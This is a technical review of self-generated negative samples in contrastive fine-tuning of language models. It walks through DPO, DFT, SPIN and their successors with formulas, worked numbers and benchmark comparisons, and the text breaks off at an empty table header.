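# Self-generated negative samples in contrastive fine-tuning of language models: difficulty, variety, sampling temperature and prompts

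## What contrastive fine-tuning asks of a bad response

Contrastive fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, a response to encourage (the chosen response) and at least one response to discourage (the negative, which many papers call the rejected response). Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the negative. Good responses usually cost money because people or a stronger model have to write them, but negatives can cost almost nothing because the model being trained can write them itself. A self-generated negative is sampled from that model or from the version of it that training started from. Whether it is worth training against depends on what the training does with a negative.

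### From tokens to whole responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which four possible next tokens have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and so probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

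The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The product of many numbers below one shrinks very fast, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log probability of about −51. A response of 200 such tokens has a log probability of about −102, even though each token is just as probable. Long responses are improbable regardless of quality, so some methods use the average log probability per token, which is about −0.51 for both responses.

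### What imitation leaves undone

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of unlabelled text. Everything they do to it afterwards is called post-training, the subject of the survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025). The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question; in most of the experiments discussed here, it has not yet been trained to chat. The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses prompts x paired with only good responses y, and minimises −log P(y | x) to make each of those responses more probable.

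Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, propose Discriminative Fine-Tuning (DFT), which contrasts each good response with several samples from the base model. They illustrate what can go wrong with SFT using a prompt that asks which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The right and wrong answers are identical up to the last token, which is "9" in the right answer and "11" in the wrong one. SFT raises the probability of "9", but the probability of "11" may stay high. Suppose "11" starts at 60% and "9" at 35%, and a few updates bring both to 48%. The loss has fallen a good deal, but the model still gives the wrong answer as often as the right one.

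The probabilities at that position add up to one, so raising the probability of "9" lowers that of other tokens, and enough repetition would push the probability of "11" close to zero. But fine-tuning is short (Guo and colleagues pass over their data two or three times), and SFT trains the model only on contexts that occur in the good response. A bad response that diverges at the third word continues through contexts that the training data never contain, so SFT does not directly make its later tokens less likely.

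Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model, on only the chosen replies from a set of paired dialogue replies, and tracked the log probability of the rejected ones. It rose along with that of the chosen replies, and was sometimes higher. The model had learned the general form of dialogue replies, which the rejected ones share. This was a pilot study on one small model, but the fine-tuning loss gives no reason to expect a different result elsewhere.

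### One good response against one bad one

The standard remedy is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for pairs of responses ranked by people. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and scores a response by how far its probability has moved from there:

r(y) = β log [ P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ]

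The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. The margin of a pair is r(chosen) − r(negative), and the loss is the pairwise logistic loss:

L = −log σ(margin), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Differentiating the loss gives an update that raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the negative, both multiplied by β and by the weight σ(−margin). The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and about 0.007 at 5. A pair at margin 5 therefore has about 75 times less effect on the model than it did at margin 0, so an easy negative soon teaches the model almost nothing.

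When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5, even one whose negative is gibberish. With β at 0.1, a margin of 5 requires the gap in log probability to widen by 50. For two responses of 200 tokens, that is only an eighth of a unit per token, up for the chosen response and down for the negative. A near miss takes longer to reach that margin than an off-topic or garbled negative, which gets there quickly because crude features separate it from the chosen response, and the same features separate many other pairs.

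Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight in the DPO update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) treats the two halves of the update separately, and its results suggest that the half that lowers the probability of the bad response matters mainly late in training and on data unlike the training set.

An easy negative can be harmful as well as unhelpful, because its small DPO weight is still above zero and multiplies a gradient that can be large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a resulting "squeezing effect". When an update pushes down a token that is already improbable, it raises the other logits in proportion to the probabilities those tokens already have. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to whatever was already most probable, which may not be the chosen response. *Learning Dynamics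 of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, traces the problem to easy negatives in particular, because their DPO weight shrinks but often not enough to suppress the gradient.

### Several bad responses at once

With several negatives for one prompt, the simplest course is to average the pairwise loss over them. DFT uses a log-sum-exp loss instead. In its cheaper variant, DFT2, the loss for one prompt with m negatives y′₁ … y′ₘ is

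L = τ log [ (1/m) Σⱼ exp( (s(y′ⱼ) − s(y)) / τ ) ]

Here s is the average log probability per token and τ is the loss temperature, a constant that the developer sets. The derivative gives each negative a share of the downward push:

wⱼ = exp( s(y′ⱼ)/τ ) / Σₖ exp( s(y′ₖ)/τ )

This is again a softmax, but over responses instead of tokens. Two negatives that score −0.5 and −1.0 split the downward push about 62 to 38 at τ = 1, 84 to 16 at τ = 0.3, and 99 to 1 at τ = 0.1. Guo and colleagues chose 0.3 for general instructions and 0.1 for mathematics, so in their DFT2 runs a negative that is clearly more likely than the others receives nearly all of the downward push.

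Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, studied the two limits of the loss temperature τ for image models. As τ approaches zero, only the hardest negative counts, and as τ grows without bound, all negatives count equally. The model learned nothing useful in the zero limit, and equal weighting did clearly worse than an ordinary τ. But equal weighting became competitive when they selected the hard negatives beforehand and dropped the rest. Training can emphasize hard negatives through the loss or through the choice of negatives, and each can partly replace the other.

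The effect of τ depends on the scale of the scores, so τ = 1.0 in DFT and τ = 0.3 in DFT2 are not comparable. The full version of DFT scores a response by its total log probability. Two 100-token responses that average −0.5 and −1.0 per token score −50 and −100, and a plain softmax at τ = 1 would give almost all the weight to the likelier one. DFT avoids this by dividing each negative's term by the probability with which the base model generated it. At τ = 1, a negative's weight then depends on how much likelier the response is under the current model than under the model and prompt that generated it.

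Guo and colleagues argue that an averaged pairwise loss does not give more weight to high-scoring negatives. That claim is too strong for the logistic loss, because its weight on each negative, σ(−margin), is larger when the negative has a higher score. If the chosen response scores −0.4 and the logistic loss is applied to the raw score differences, the two negatives above get weights of 0.475 and 0.354, a split of 57 to 43. This split is milder than DFT2's, but it also puts more weight on the higher-scoring negative.

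The larger difference is in how the losses weight negatives once the chosen response has pulled ahead. Under DPO, each negative's weight shrinks as the gap widens. In the DFT2 formula, the weights always add up to one, so a lone negative, or one among equally easy negatives, keeps the same weight however wide the gap. DFT's algorithm softens this by comparing each new batch of negatives with a running average of earlier ones. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a contrastive loss whose sum also includes the chosen response, so easy negatives can lose weight together. With one negative, this loss reduces to DPO, and with four negatives, all at margin 5, their combined weight is under 3%.

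### Two temperatures

The loss temperature has a namesake. Sampling temperature, T, is a setting for generating text, and it divides the logits z before softmax:

p_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the top token has a probability of 87% at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2. Lower temperatures make text more predictable, and higher temperatures make it more random. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the top token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that needs no logits. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

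The two formulas have the same shape, so they are easy to confuse. T affects which negatives the model generates, while τ affects how the update is divided among them during training. Guo and colleagues sampled their negatives at T = 0.7 and then trained at τ = 1.0 or 0.3, and they could have changed either setting independently. At the extreme of T = 0, however, every sample for a given prompt is the same text, so all shares are equal regardless of τ.

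### Where hard negatives came from

The idea that a negative should be difficult is older than chat models. It comes from metric learning, where a model learns to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. By about 2015, metric learning researchers had found that the most useful dissimilar pairs to train on were those the model still placed close together. But some were too hard, and "semi-hard" ones worked better, as Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) recount in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*.

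The clearest test of this idea comes from text retrieval. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how well the vectors match. Its negatives are irrelevant documents, and in a collection of millions, almost all of these are obviously irrelevant. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, pointed out that a negative with almost no loss has almost no gradient, so randomly drawn documents contribute little to training. They searched the whole collection with the retriever they were training, used top-ranked documents that nobody had marked as relevant as negatives, and updated the search index as the model changed.

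A standard test of passage search scores a retriever by how near the top it ranks the first relevant passage, with 1 being perfect. A retriever trained with random negatives scored 0.261, one trained with negatives from a keyword search scored 0.299, and one trained with its own mistakes as negatives, after a warm-up on keyword negatives, scored 0.330. The retriever's mistakes were renewed during training, and it was several years before anyone tried the same with chat models.

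Robinson and colleagues give two principles for choosing a negative. It should truly differ in kind from the item it is compared with, and the model should currently place it close to that item. Because they had no labels, they could satisfy only the second principle directly and had to rely on estimation for the first.

Jin and colleagues extend the analogy to language models. The prompt is the query, the set of all possible responses is the collection, and generating a response amounts to retrieving one. The analogy is useful, but different things are scarce in the two settings. A retriever's collection is full of documents that are certainly bad, and the work lies in finding the difficult ones. A language model's samples are probable more or less by construction, at least at ordinary temperatures, but we can't assume they are bad.

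### Three meanings of "hard"

In retrieval, the same similarity score ranks the documents and enters the loss, so that score is the natural measure of how hard a negative is. For language models, "hard" has at least three meanings. A negative can be hard because the model assigns it a high probability, because it is nearly as good as the chosen response, or because its wording is similar to that of the chosen response. The probability can be computed from the model itself. Measuring quality requires a judge, commonly a reward model, which is a separate model that scores responses. Similarity of wording can be measured by comparing the two texts alone.

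Suppose the chosen response is "The bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9 is 9.9." Some possible negatives, with rough judgements for a model prone to this mistake:

| Negative | Probability | Quality | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9 is 9.11." | high | wrong | differs at the end |
| "The bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9 is purple." | very low | wrong | differs at the end |
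| "9.9, because 0.90 is more than 0.11." | moderate | as good | mostly different |
| A page of sound explanation with one slip in it | high per token, very low as a whole | nearly as good | mostly different |

No two columns agree in every row. The last row also shows that probability is an ambiguous measure of difficulty, because a long response can be hard by its average probability per token and easy by its total probability. DPO weights each pair by how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model, not by how high they are.

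Jin and colleagues rank negatives for language models from easiest to hardest: an unrelated response, a response to a related prompt, a wrong response sampled at high temperature, and a wrong response sampled at low temperature. They order the first two by relevance to the prompt and the last two by probability under the model, on the assumption that the model is already fairly good. The ranking does not measure how close a wrong response is to being correct.

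These meanings affect training in different ways. Probability enters the loss directly, through the shares and weights above. Quality does not enter the loss and matters only when somebody chooses which text to label as the negative. Resemblance determines which tokens the update affects. In the first row of the table, the two responses share every token up to the last number. Under DPO, the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly, so the whole update falls on the choice between "9" and "11". With the page of explanation, little cancels, so the update pushes down the probability of every sentence in it, including the sound ones.

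### Variety and false negatives

Variety is the extent to which the negatives for one prompt differ from one another. It too can be measured in more than one way, because four responses can use different words and make the same mistake. If four negatives are near-copies, the log-sum-exp loss gives each about a quarter of the weight, and their gradients point in nearly the same direction, so the update is close to what one of them would produce alone.

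A false negative is a response that is treated as bad in training although it is as good as the chosen one, as in the third row of the table. The loss does not distinguish it from other negatives, so it lowers its probability too. Robinson and colleagues note that the risk grows with hardness, because the items closest to the anchor, the example under comparison, are also the most likely to be of the same kind. Wang and Liu found a related problem with the loss temperature, τ. A very low τ puts the heaviest penalties on the nearest neighbours, many of which share the anchor's meaning, and so breaks up groupings that the model should keep. In the two-negative example above, if the likelier response were correct, then at τ = 0.3 a correct response would receive 84% of the downward push.

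The better a model already is, the more of its self-generated negatives are false, meaning that they are actually good answers. If a model answers each prompt correctly 40% of the time and its samples are used as negatives without checking, two in five negatives are false. The chance that a prompt has at least one false negative is 64% with two independent samples and 87% with four. Where answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics, a developer can discard the correct ones. DFT trains on its samples unchecked. For general instructions, Guo and colleagues instead tried to make good answers rarer by placing an adversarial system message, "You are an unhelpful assistant," before the user's prompt to make the model answer badly.

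## The view that a model's own samples are good enough

The most optimistic view of self-generated negatives is that a developer can assume they are worse than the chosen responses and train against all of them without having human raters or a reward model check them. SPIN made this approach well known in January 2024. DFT followed in February 2025 with the fullest argument for it and the most direct test.

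### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already been through SFT. More SFT on the same data achieves little at that point, yet the model's responses are still visibly worse than the ones it was trained on. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) trains on that difference, in rounds:

1. Sample a response y′ from the current model for each prompt x in the fine-tuning data.
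2. Train a new copy of the model to prefer the response y in the data to y′.
3. Make the new copy the current model and start again.

The loss in step 2 is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model P_t as the reference and λ in place of β:

L = −log σ( λ log [ P(y | x) / P_t(y | x) ] − λ log [ P(y′ | x) / P_t(y′ | x) ] )

Each round uses new samples and a new reference, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and therefore a weight of 0.5. Pairs that no longer changed the model by the end of one round are replaced with new ones in the next.

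Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a version of Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, after SFT on 200,000 dialogues. They describe the chosen responses as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues, so the model was learning from a stronger one. They sampled responses to 50,000 of the prompts and trained on them for two passes. From the second round on, they added the previous round's samples to the new ones. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects).

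| Stage | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

Extra training time does not explain the gain. Another pass of SFT over the dialogues lowered the average to 57.23, and extra passes within round 1 never reached the level of round 2. DPO from the same starting model, on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, reached 61.31. SPIN passed that score in its second round without any judged pairs. But when Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the judged pairs after SPIN's last round, the average rose further, to 64.05.

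The gains also shrank quickly, from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. SPIN has been less steady in later tests on other models. In *IRIS* (2026), for example, its scores peaked partway through and then declined.

### Why unchecked samples can work

The obvious objection is that some of the samples may be false negatives. Chen and colleagues answer this with a theorem about when training stops.

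Suppose the model already produces responses with exactly the same probabilities as the source of the data. Then y and y′ are draws from the same distribution, and either was equally likely to be the chosen response. If a change to the model gives one pair a margin of 2, it gives the swapped pair, which is equally common, a margin of −2. The losses are 0.13 and 2.13, an average of 1.13, compared with 0.69 on each pair if the model doesn't change. Because the loss is convex, no other margin lowers the average either, so training leaves the model unchanged. If the model differs from the data, the other half of the theorem shows that a lower loss exists for a suitable λ, so training can still change the model.

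A second theorem gives the model that would minimise the loss in each round:

P_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ P_t(y | x) × [ P_data(y | x) / P_t(y | x) ]^(1/λ)

Responses that the model produces more often than they appear in the data become less likely, and those it produces less often become more likely. A good response that the model produces as often as it appears in the data has a ratio of one, so the formula doesn't change its weight. It appears equally often as a negative and as a chosen response, and the two effects cancel. This is the best argument for not checking the samples. On this account, a useful negative is a response the model writes too often, and sampling finds such responses in proportion to how often the model writes them.

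This account fits real datasets less well, because most have only one response per prompt. If the model samples a good paraphrase of that response, the paraphrase almost certainly never appears as the chosen response to the same prompt. Any cancelling therefore has to come from the model generalising across similar prompts.

Convergence also depends on λ. For any two responses, the error is the difference between the model's gap in log probability and the gap in the data. The formula multiplies this error by 1 − 1/λ each round, so the rounds converge only if λ is above one half. The error disappears in one round at λ = 1 and shrinks by a fifth each round at λ = 5, but at λ = 0.1 it changes sign and becomes nine times as large. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, where they used 5. Their early rounds presumably worked because two passes at a low learning rate stop well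 short of the minimum that the theorem describes, so the theorem doesn't explain much of the scores.

At best, SPIN teaches a model to imitate the responses in its training data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an overview from October 2026, presents it as a way to recover a demonstration-level policy, meaning a model about as good as those responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit.

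### DFT's objective

DFT skips the preliminary SFT and the repeated rounds. It starts from a pretrained model, generates its negatives in advance and trains once. Guo and colleagues take the idea from ordinary classification. An image classifier that learns to label a photograph "dog" needs nobody to tell it that "dog" is preferable to "cat", since raising the probability of one label lowers the others. DFT treats a whole response as a label, and the set of labels, 𝒴, is every possible text:

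P_d(y | x) = exp( s(y)/τ ) / Σ_{y′ ∈ 𝒴} exp( s(y′)/τ )

Here s(y) is the model's score for the response and τ is the loss temperature. Taking −τ log P_d gives the loss for one example:

L = −s(y) + τ log Σ_{y′ ∈ 𝒴} exp( s(y′)/τ )

In the full version of DFT, s(y) is the log probability of the response, so the first term is exactly the SFT loss. The second term penalizes all texts to which the model assigns high probability, good or bad, including the chosen response.

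Nobody can compute that sum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰¹ texts of 200 tokens. DFT therefore estimates it from samples, and Guo and colleagues ask three things of the distribution that supplies them:

- it is easy to sample from;
- the probability of any sample is computable;
- its samples are likely to be bad answers to the prompt.

The base model satisfies the first two conditions. A collection of wrong answers written by people would fail the second, because nobody knows how likely each answer was to be written. The third is an assumption, which Guo and colleagues try to make more likely to hold with the adversarial system message.

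### Estimating the sum

Samples from the base model over-represent the texts to which it assigns high probability, so a plain average would be misleading. Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each sample's term by the probability of drawing it. Suppose there are only three texts, with terms of 6, 3 and 1, and the sampler draws them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing gives 12, 12 and 4. Over many draws, the average of these values approaches 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, which equals the sum of the original terms, 6 + 3 + 1.

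This works for any sampler that can produce every text, including one that produces mostly good answers, so the estimate is correct even without the third property. That property matters because training uses only a few samples per prompt, and those are the texts it makes less likely.

The logarithm causes a further difficulty. Write g for the sum. The gradient of log g is the gradient of g divided by g, and dividing by a noisy estimate introduces a bias. If the true value is 1 and small batches give 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the estimates average out correctly, but their reciprocals average 1.33. DFT reduces the problem by keeping a running estimate u for each prompt:

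u_new = (1 − γ) u_old + γ × (the estimate from this batch)

It then divides by u_new. The constant γ lies between zero and one, and u starts at 1.

The running estimate also lets the downward push on a negative fade as the negative becomes less probable. Suppose there is a single negative with importance-weighted term r, so its push has weight r / u_new. With γ = 1, the old value drops out and u_new equals r, so the weight is always 1, however improbable the negative has become. Keeping even a tenth of the old value is enough to let the push fade. With γ = 0.9 and an old value of 1, a negative whose term has fallen to 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.09. The chosen response keeps its full weight throughout.

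The DFT2 variant drops the division by the base model's probabilities, so it doesn't need to compute or store them. The drawback is that its penalty is an average over the texts the base model tends to write, rather than an estimate of the sum over all texts, so the objective depends on the choice of sampler.

### The test on Mistral-7B

For their main test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response as judged by GPT-4. They kept only the better responses and sampled negatives from the base model. They then trained on the same negatives with several other losses, including SimPO and ORPO. SimPO is a pairwise loss that uses no reference model and, like DFT2, scores a response by its average log probability per token. ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, adds a pairwise term to the ordinary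 SFT loss.

The average in this table covers IFEval and the six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Training | Average of seven | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no negatives | 61.79 | 49.72 | 45.26 |
| DFT | 62.84 | 51.20 | 48.22 |
| DFT2 | 62.56 | 51.20 | 45.49 |
| ORPO | 61.97 | 53.41 | 45.41 |
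| SimPO with an added SFT loss | 60.13 | 43.62 | 42.53 |
| SPIN | 57.80 | 23.11 | 46.02 |
| SimPO | 51.40 | 18.85 | 2.58 |

DFT beats SFT by about one point. SPIN and SimPO score well below SFT, so with these losses the model would have performed better without negatives.

The losses are concentrated in IFEval and GSM8K. IFEval accounts for about 95% of SPIN's deficit against SFT, and on the other six benchmarks the two are within a quarter of a point on average. SimPO loses 31 points on IFEval and 43 on GSM8K, but is slightly ahead of SFT on average across the remaining five. Those five are multiple-choice tests, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers, whereas IFEval and GSM8K require the model to write a response. A model that scores 2.58 on GSM8K when its multiple-choice results have not fallen has probably lost more of its ability to produce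 a usable answer than of its knowledge.

The likely cause is how the losses treat the chosen response. SPIN and SimPO depend only on the gap between the two responses, and a model can widen that gap by making both less likely, as long as the negative falls further. Once the gap is wide, both the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the negative fade. DFT and ORPO keep the full SFT push on the chosen response. In the SimPO rows, adding an SFT loss without changing the negatives recovers 40 points on GSM8K and 25 on IFEval, which supports this explanation.

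This comparison puts SPIN at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues designed it for a model that has already learned to answer prompts, and they generate new samples every round. Here it started from a pretrained model and had one fixed set of negatives. Their results do not show whether SPIN harms instruction following under its intended conditions, because they did not use IFEval. They reported a rise from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of written chat responses, so a general collapse seems unlikely.

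Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics questions with worked solutions. SFT on this data scored 77.7 on GSM8K and 28.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. DFT scored 79.15 and 28.34, and DFT2 scored 78.77 and 28.62. They also tested Qwen-0.5B, a much smaller model, and Llama3-8B, and concluded overall that DFT consistently outperforms SFT. More strikingly, they describe DFT, which uses no judge, as comparable to, and sometimes better than, SFT followed by training on judged preference pairs.

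### What the loss contributes

When Guo and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes the running estimate, DFT's average fell from 62.84 to 52.45, although the negatives and the intended objective were unchanged. They attribute the fall to a less accurate gradient. The fixed weight described above probably explains much of it, because training then keeps lowering the probability of negatives that the model has almost stopped producing. Chen and colleagues had rejected a linear loss for SPIN for a similar reason. Such a loss has no lower bound, so continued training drives the scores of the negatives towards minus infinity.

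With the full version of DFT, Guo and colleagues got their best results on UltraFeedback at τ = 1. This is awkward because the negatives would have no effect at that setting if DFT estimated its penalty perfectly. The penalty becomes the logarithm of Σ P(y′ | x), the summed probability of every possible response. Those probabilities add up to one, and log 1 is 0, so the exact objective is plain SFT.

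Whatever DFT gains over SFT at this setting must therefore come from errors in the estimate. One source of error is that each prompt has only a few samples, drawn in advance. The downward pushes cancel over all possible responses but not over a handful, so training does lower the probability of those texts. Another is the sampling temperature of 0.7, which favours likely texts more than the base model's probabilities do. Unless the weights allow for this, the most likely texts are pushed down further. Either effect could be useful, since both discourage what the base model habitually writes, but the derivation from a sum over all possible texts does not explain why they would be. The derivation does suggest why the running estimate is so valuable. The estimate u starts at 1, which is the correct value of g at τ = 1, and setting γ to 1 replaces that value with a noisy one.

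DFT2 avoids this difficulty because average log probabilities at τ = 0.3 do not add up to a constant. Since its penalty is real and it still beat SFT by 0.77 points, DFT2 is the clearer evidence that unchecked samples can help.

SPIN has a version of the same problem at the start of each round, when all pairs have equal weight and the negatives come from the model being trained. The gradients that lower the negatives' probabilities cancel when averaged over all possible samples at T = 1, so the first step is a scaled-down SFT step. The negatives begin to matter only once the model has moved away from its previous version and some pairs carry more weight than others, and their effect then depends on the loss.

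Later work on self-generated negatives has mostly kept the samples and changed the loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat SPIN as a contest in which a reward function learns to separate the data from the model's samples, while the model learns to earn that reward. Under SPIN's logistic loss, the ideal reward for a response is log(P_data / P_model), up to a constant. It goes to minus infinity for a response that never appears in the data, and with one chosen response per prompt, that describes nearly every sample. Li and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the reward, with strength c, and the ideal reward becomes

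r(y) = (1/c) × ( P_data − P_model ) / ( P_data + P_model )

The bounded reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c, and it is zero for a response that the data and the model produce equally often. The change is motivated by prompts for which the model's sample is at least as good as the reference response, which are the hardest case for this view. Bounding the reward limits the harm from training on such a pair, but it does not identify which pairs these are.

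*SPACE* (2025) also keeps the self-generated samples, but its loss classifies each response separately as real or generated instead of comparing two. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) introduces T-SPIN, which compares responses in threes. *IRIS* tests these methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, over ten benchmarks. SPIN averaged 53.88, the bounded loss of Li and colleagues 54.21, SPACE 54.52, T-SPIN 55.73, and the new method, also called IRIS, 56.18. With 50,000 annotated examples, IRIS scored 3.99 points higher than SFT on the full 200,000. The negatives differ between methods, because each method samples from the model it has trained. Even so, a better loss raised the average by over two points with the same kind of negative.

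The loss also matters when the quality of each sample is known. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on all of its own answers to mathematics problems and weights each answer by a reward, which is negative for a bad answer. Multiplying the ordinary loss by this reward made the loss unbounded, and training collapsed. With a stabilised loss, training on all the answers worked better than the usual practice of discarding the bad ones.

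The same pattern appears with negatives from other models. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tests models that fill gaps in code, using negatives that stronger models wrote and a panel of judges scored for difficulty. DPO collapsed on these pairs, while ORPO did about as well as SFT on the chosen responses alone. Guo and colleagues also found ORPO almost level with SFT and a purely pairwise loss far worse. Even carefully selected hard negatives can fail, and the quality of the samples has little chance to show without a suitable loss. A poor result with self-generated negatives is therefore weak evidence that they were too easy.

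### The limits of the evidence

DFT's advantage over SFT is small. It gained 2.96 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and 1.48 points on IFEval, which has about 540 prompts. With test sets of those sizes, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on IFEval. DFT improved on several benchmarks at once, which makes pure chance less likely, but results from a second group would be stronger evidence than these calculations. Guo and colleagues published DFT at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and no independent replication of the main comparison seems to have appeared since. Search results are misleading here because *On the Generalization of SFT* introduced an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, which multiplies each token's SFT loss by the token's probability and uses no negatives.

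*DisCO*, a follow-up by Li, Lin and colleagues, including DFT's senior author, Tianbao Yang, applies discriminative training to reasoning models, but with a reward that marks each answer as right or wrong. When answers are that easy to check, there is little reason to simply assume that they are bad.

The models in these tests are also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the main test's conditions favoured the assumption. The chosen responses had each won a comparison judged by GPT-4, while the negatives came from a pretrained model, which often continues a prompt without properly answering it. Most of the negatives were therefore probably worse than the chosen responses, with or without an adversarial system message. The test provides little evidence about models whose ordinary responses are nearly as good as the data.

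Guo and colleagues varied the number of negatives, the sampling temperature and the prompt, but each time they scored only the finished model, not the samples. They do not report how many samples a judge would have rated below the chosen response, or how probable the samples were compared with the chosen responses. A one-point gain could have come from negatives that were mostly hard, or from a few hard ones among many that taught the model nothing.

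## The view that a model's own samples stop teaching as it improves

Negatives that help in the first round of training may be useless by the fourth. Two papers from one research group, *SPACE* (December 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (January 2026), argue that SPIN's design makes this unavoidable. As the model improves, its samples come to resemble the chosen responses. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two, so once the gap closes, the loss no longer guides training. In the extreme case that both papers consider, the sample y′ is identical to the chosen response y. The margin is then zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every possible model, so all models are equally optimal. On this account, a model trained past that point drifts and gets worse.

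### Whether the loss really goes flat

The view is correct in the extreme case, where the two responses in a pair are identical. The loss is then the same for every model, so its gradient is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. This wastes computation but does no damage, so it doesn't explain a decline.

The case is also extremely rare. A model whose distribution matches that of the data does not reproduce the data's texts, any more than two fair dice always show the same face. A particular 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 turns up about once in 10⁴⁴ samples. The realistic limit is one where the distributions match but the texts differ, and there SPIN's theorem applies. Positive margins on some pairs mean negative ones on the swapped pairs, so by Jensen's inequality the convex loss rises on average. For small margins the average is roughly

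average loss ≈ log 2 + (average of margin²) / 8

The loss is therefore shaped like a bowl with the current model at the bottom, and it holds the model in place.

The loss would be flat if it were linear in the margin, because positive and negative margins would then cancel exactly. *SPACE* also writes SPIN's loss as the difference between two separate losses, one for each response, which would average to zero for every model once the distributions matched. But Chen and colleagues apply the logistic loss to the difference between the two rewards, which makes the loss bowl-shaped. The confusion between matching distributions and identical texts also appears in the proof of *SPACE*'s stability theorem, which moves from one to the other in a single step.

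The objection is more convincing for finite data. A real dataset doesn't contain the swapped pairs, so the gradients don't cancel exactly even when y and y′ come from the same distribution. The remaining gradient is noise that averages to zero. It is small over 50,000 pairs, but about 28 times larger in a batch of 64. A large model can also memorise which text in each pair is labelled "chosen", which lowers the training loss without teaching it anything about other prompts. As samples approach the data, the useful part of the gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't. This form of the objection implies only that gains will level off and scores will fluctuate, perhaps with some decline from memorisation.

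Gains can shrink from round to round because less error remains to be removed, so shrinking gains alone are not a sign of instability. When λ is at least 1, each ideal round of SPIN multiplies the model's error by 1 − 1/λ. Li and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the data, the average of log(P_data / P_model) over responses in the data, shrinks at least as fast.

In theory, the lower λ in SPIN's early rounds risks overshooting. Chen and colleagues recommend raising λ for stability as the model's outputs approach the data. They also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the third and fourth rounds.

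### SPIN round by round

The main evidence for the objection is that SPIN's scores fall in later rounds. *SPACE* reports five rounds of training, starting from the pretrained Mistral-7B and using 50,000 examples from UltraChat, the dialogues that Chen and colleagues used. In each round, the current model wrote one new response per prompt, and training made two passes over the pairs. The averages cover ten benchmarks. The SPACE columns show the paper's proposed replacement for SPIN.

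| Stage | SPIN, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, average | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
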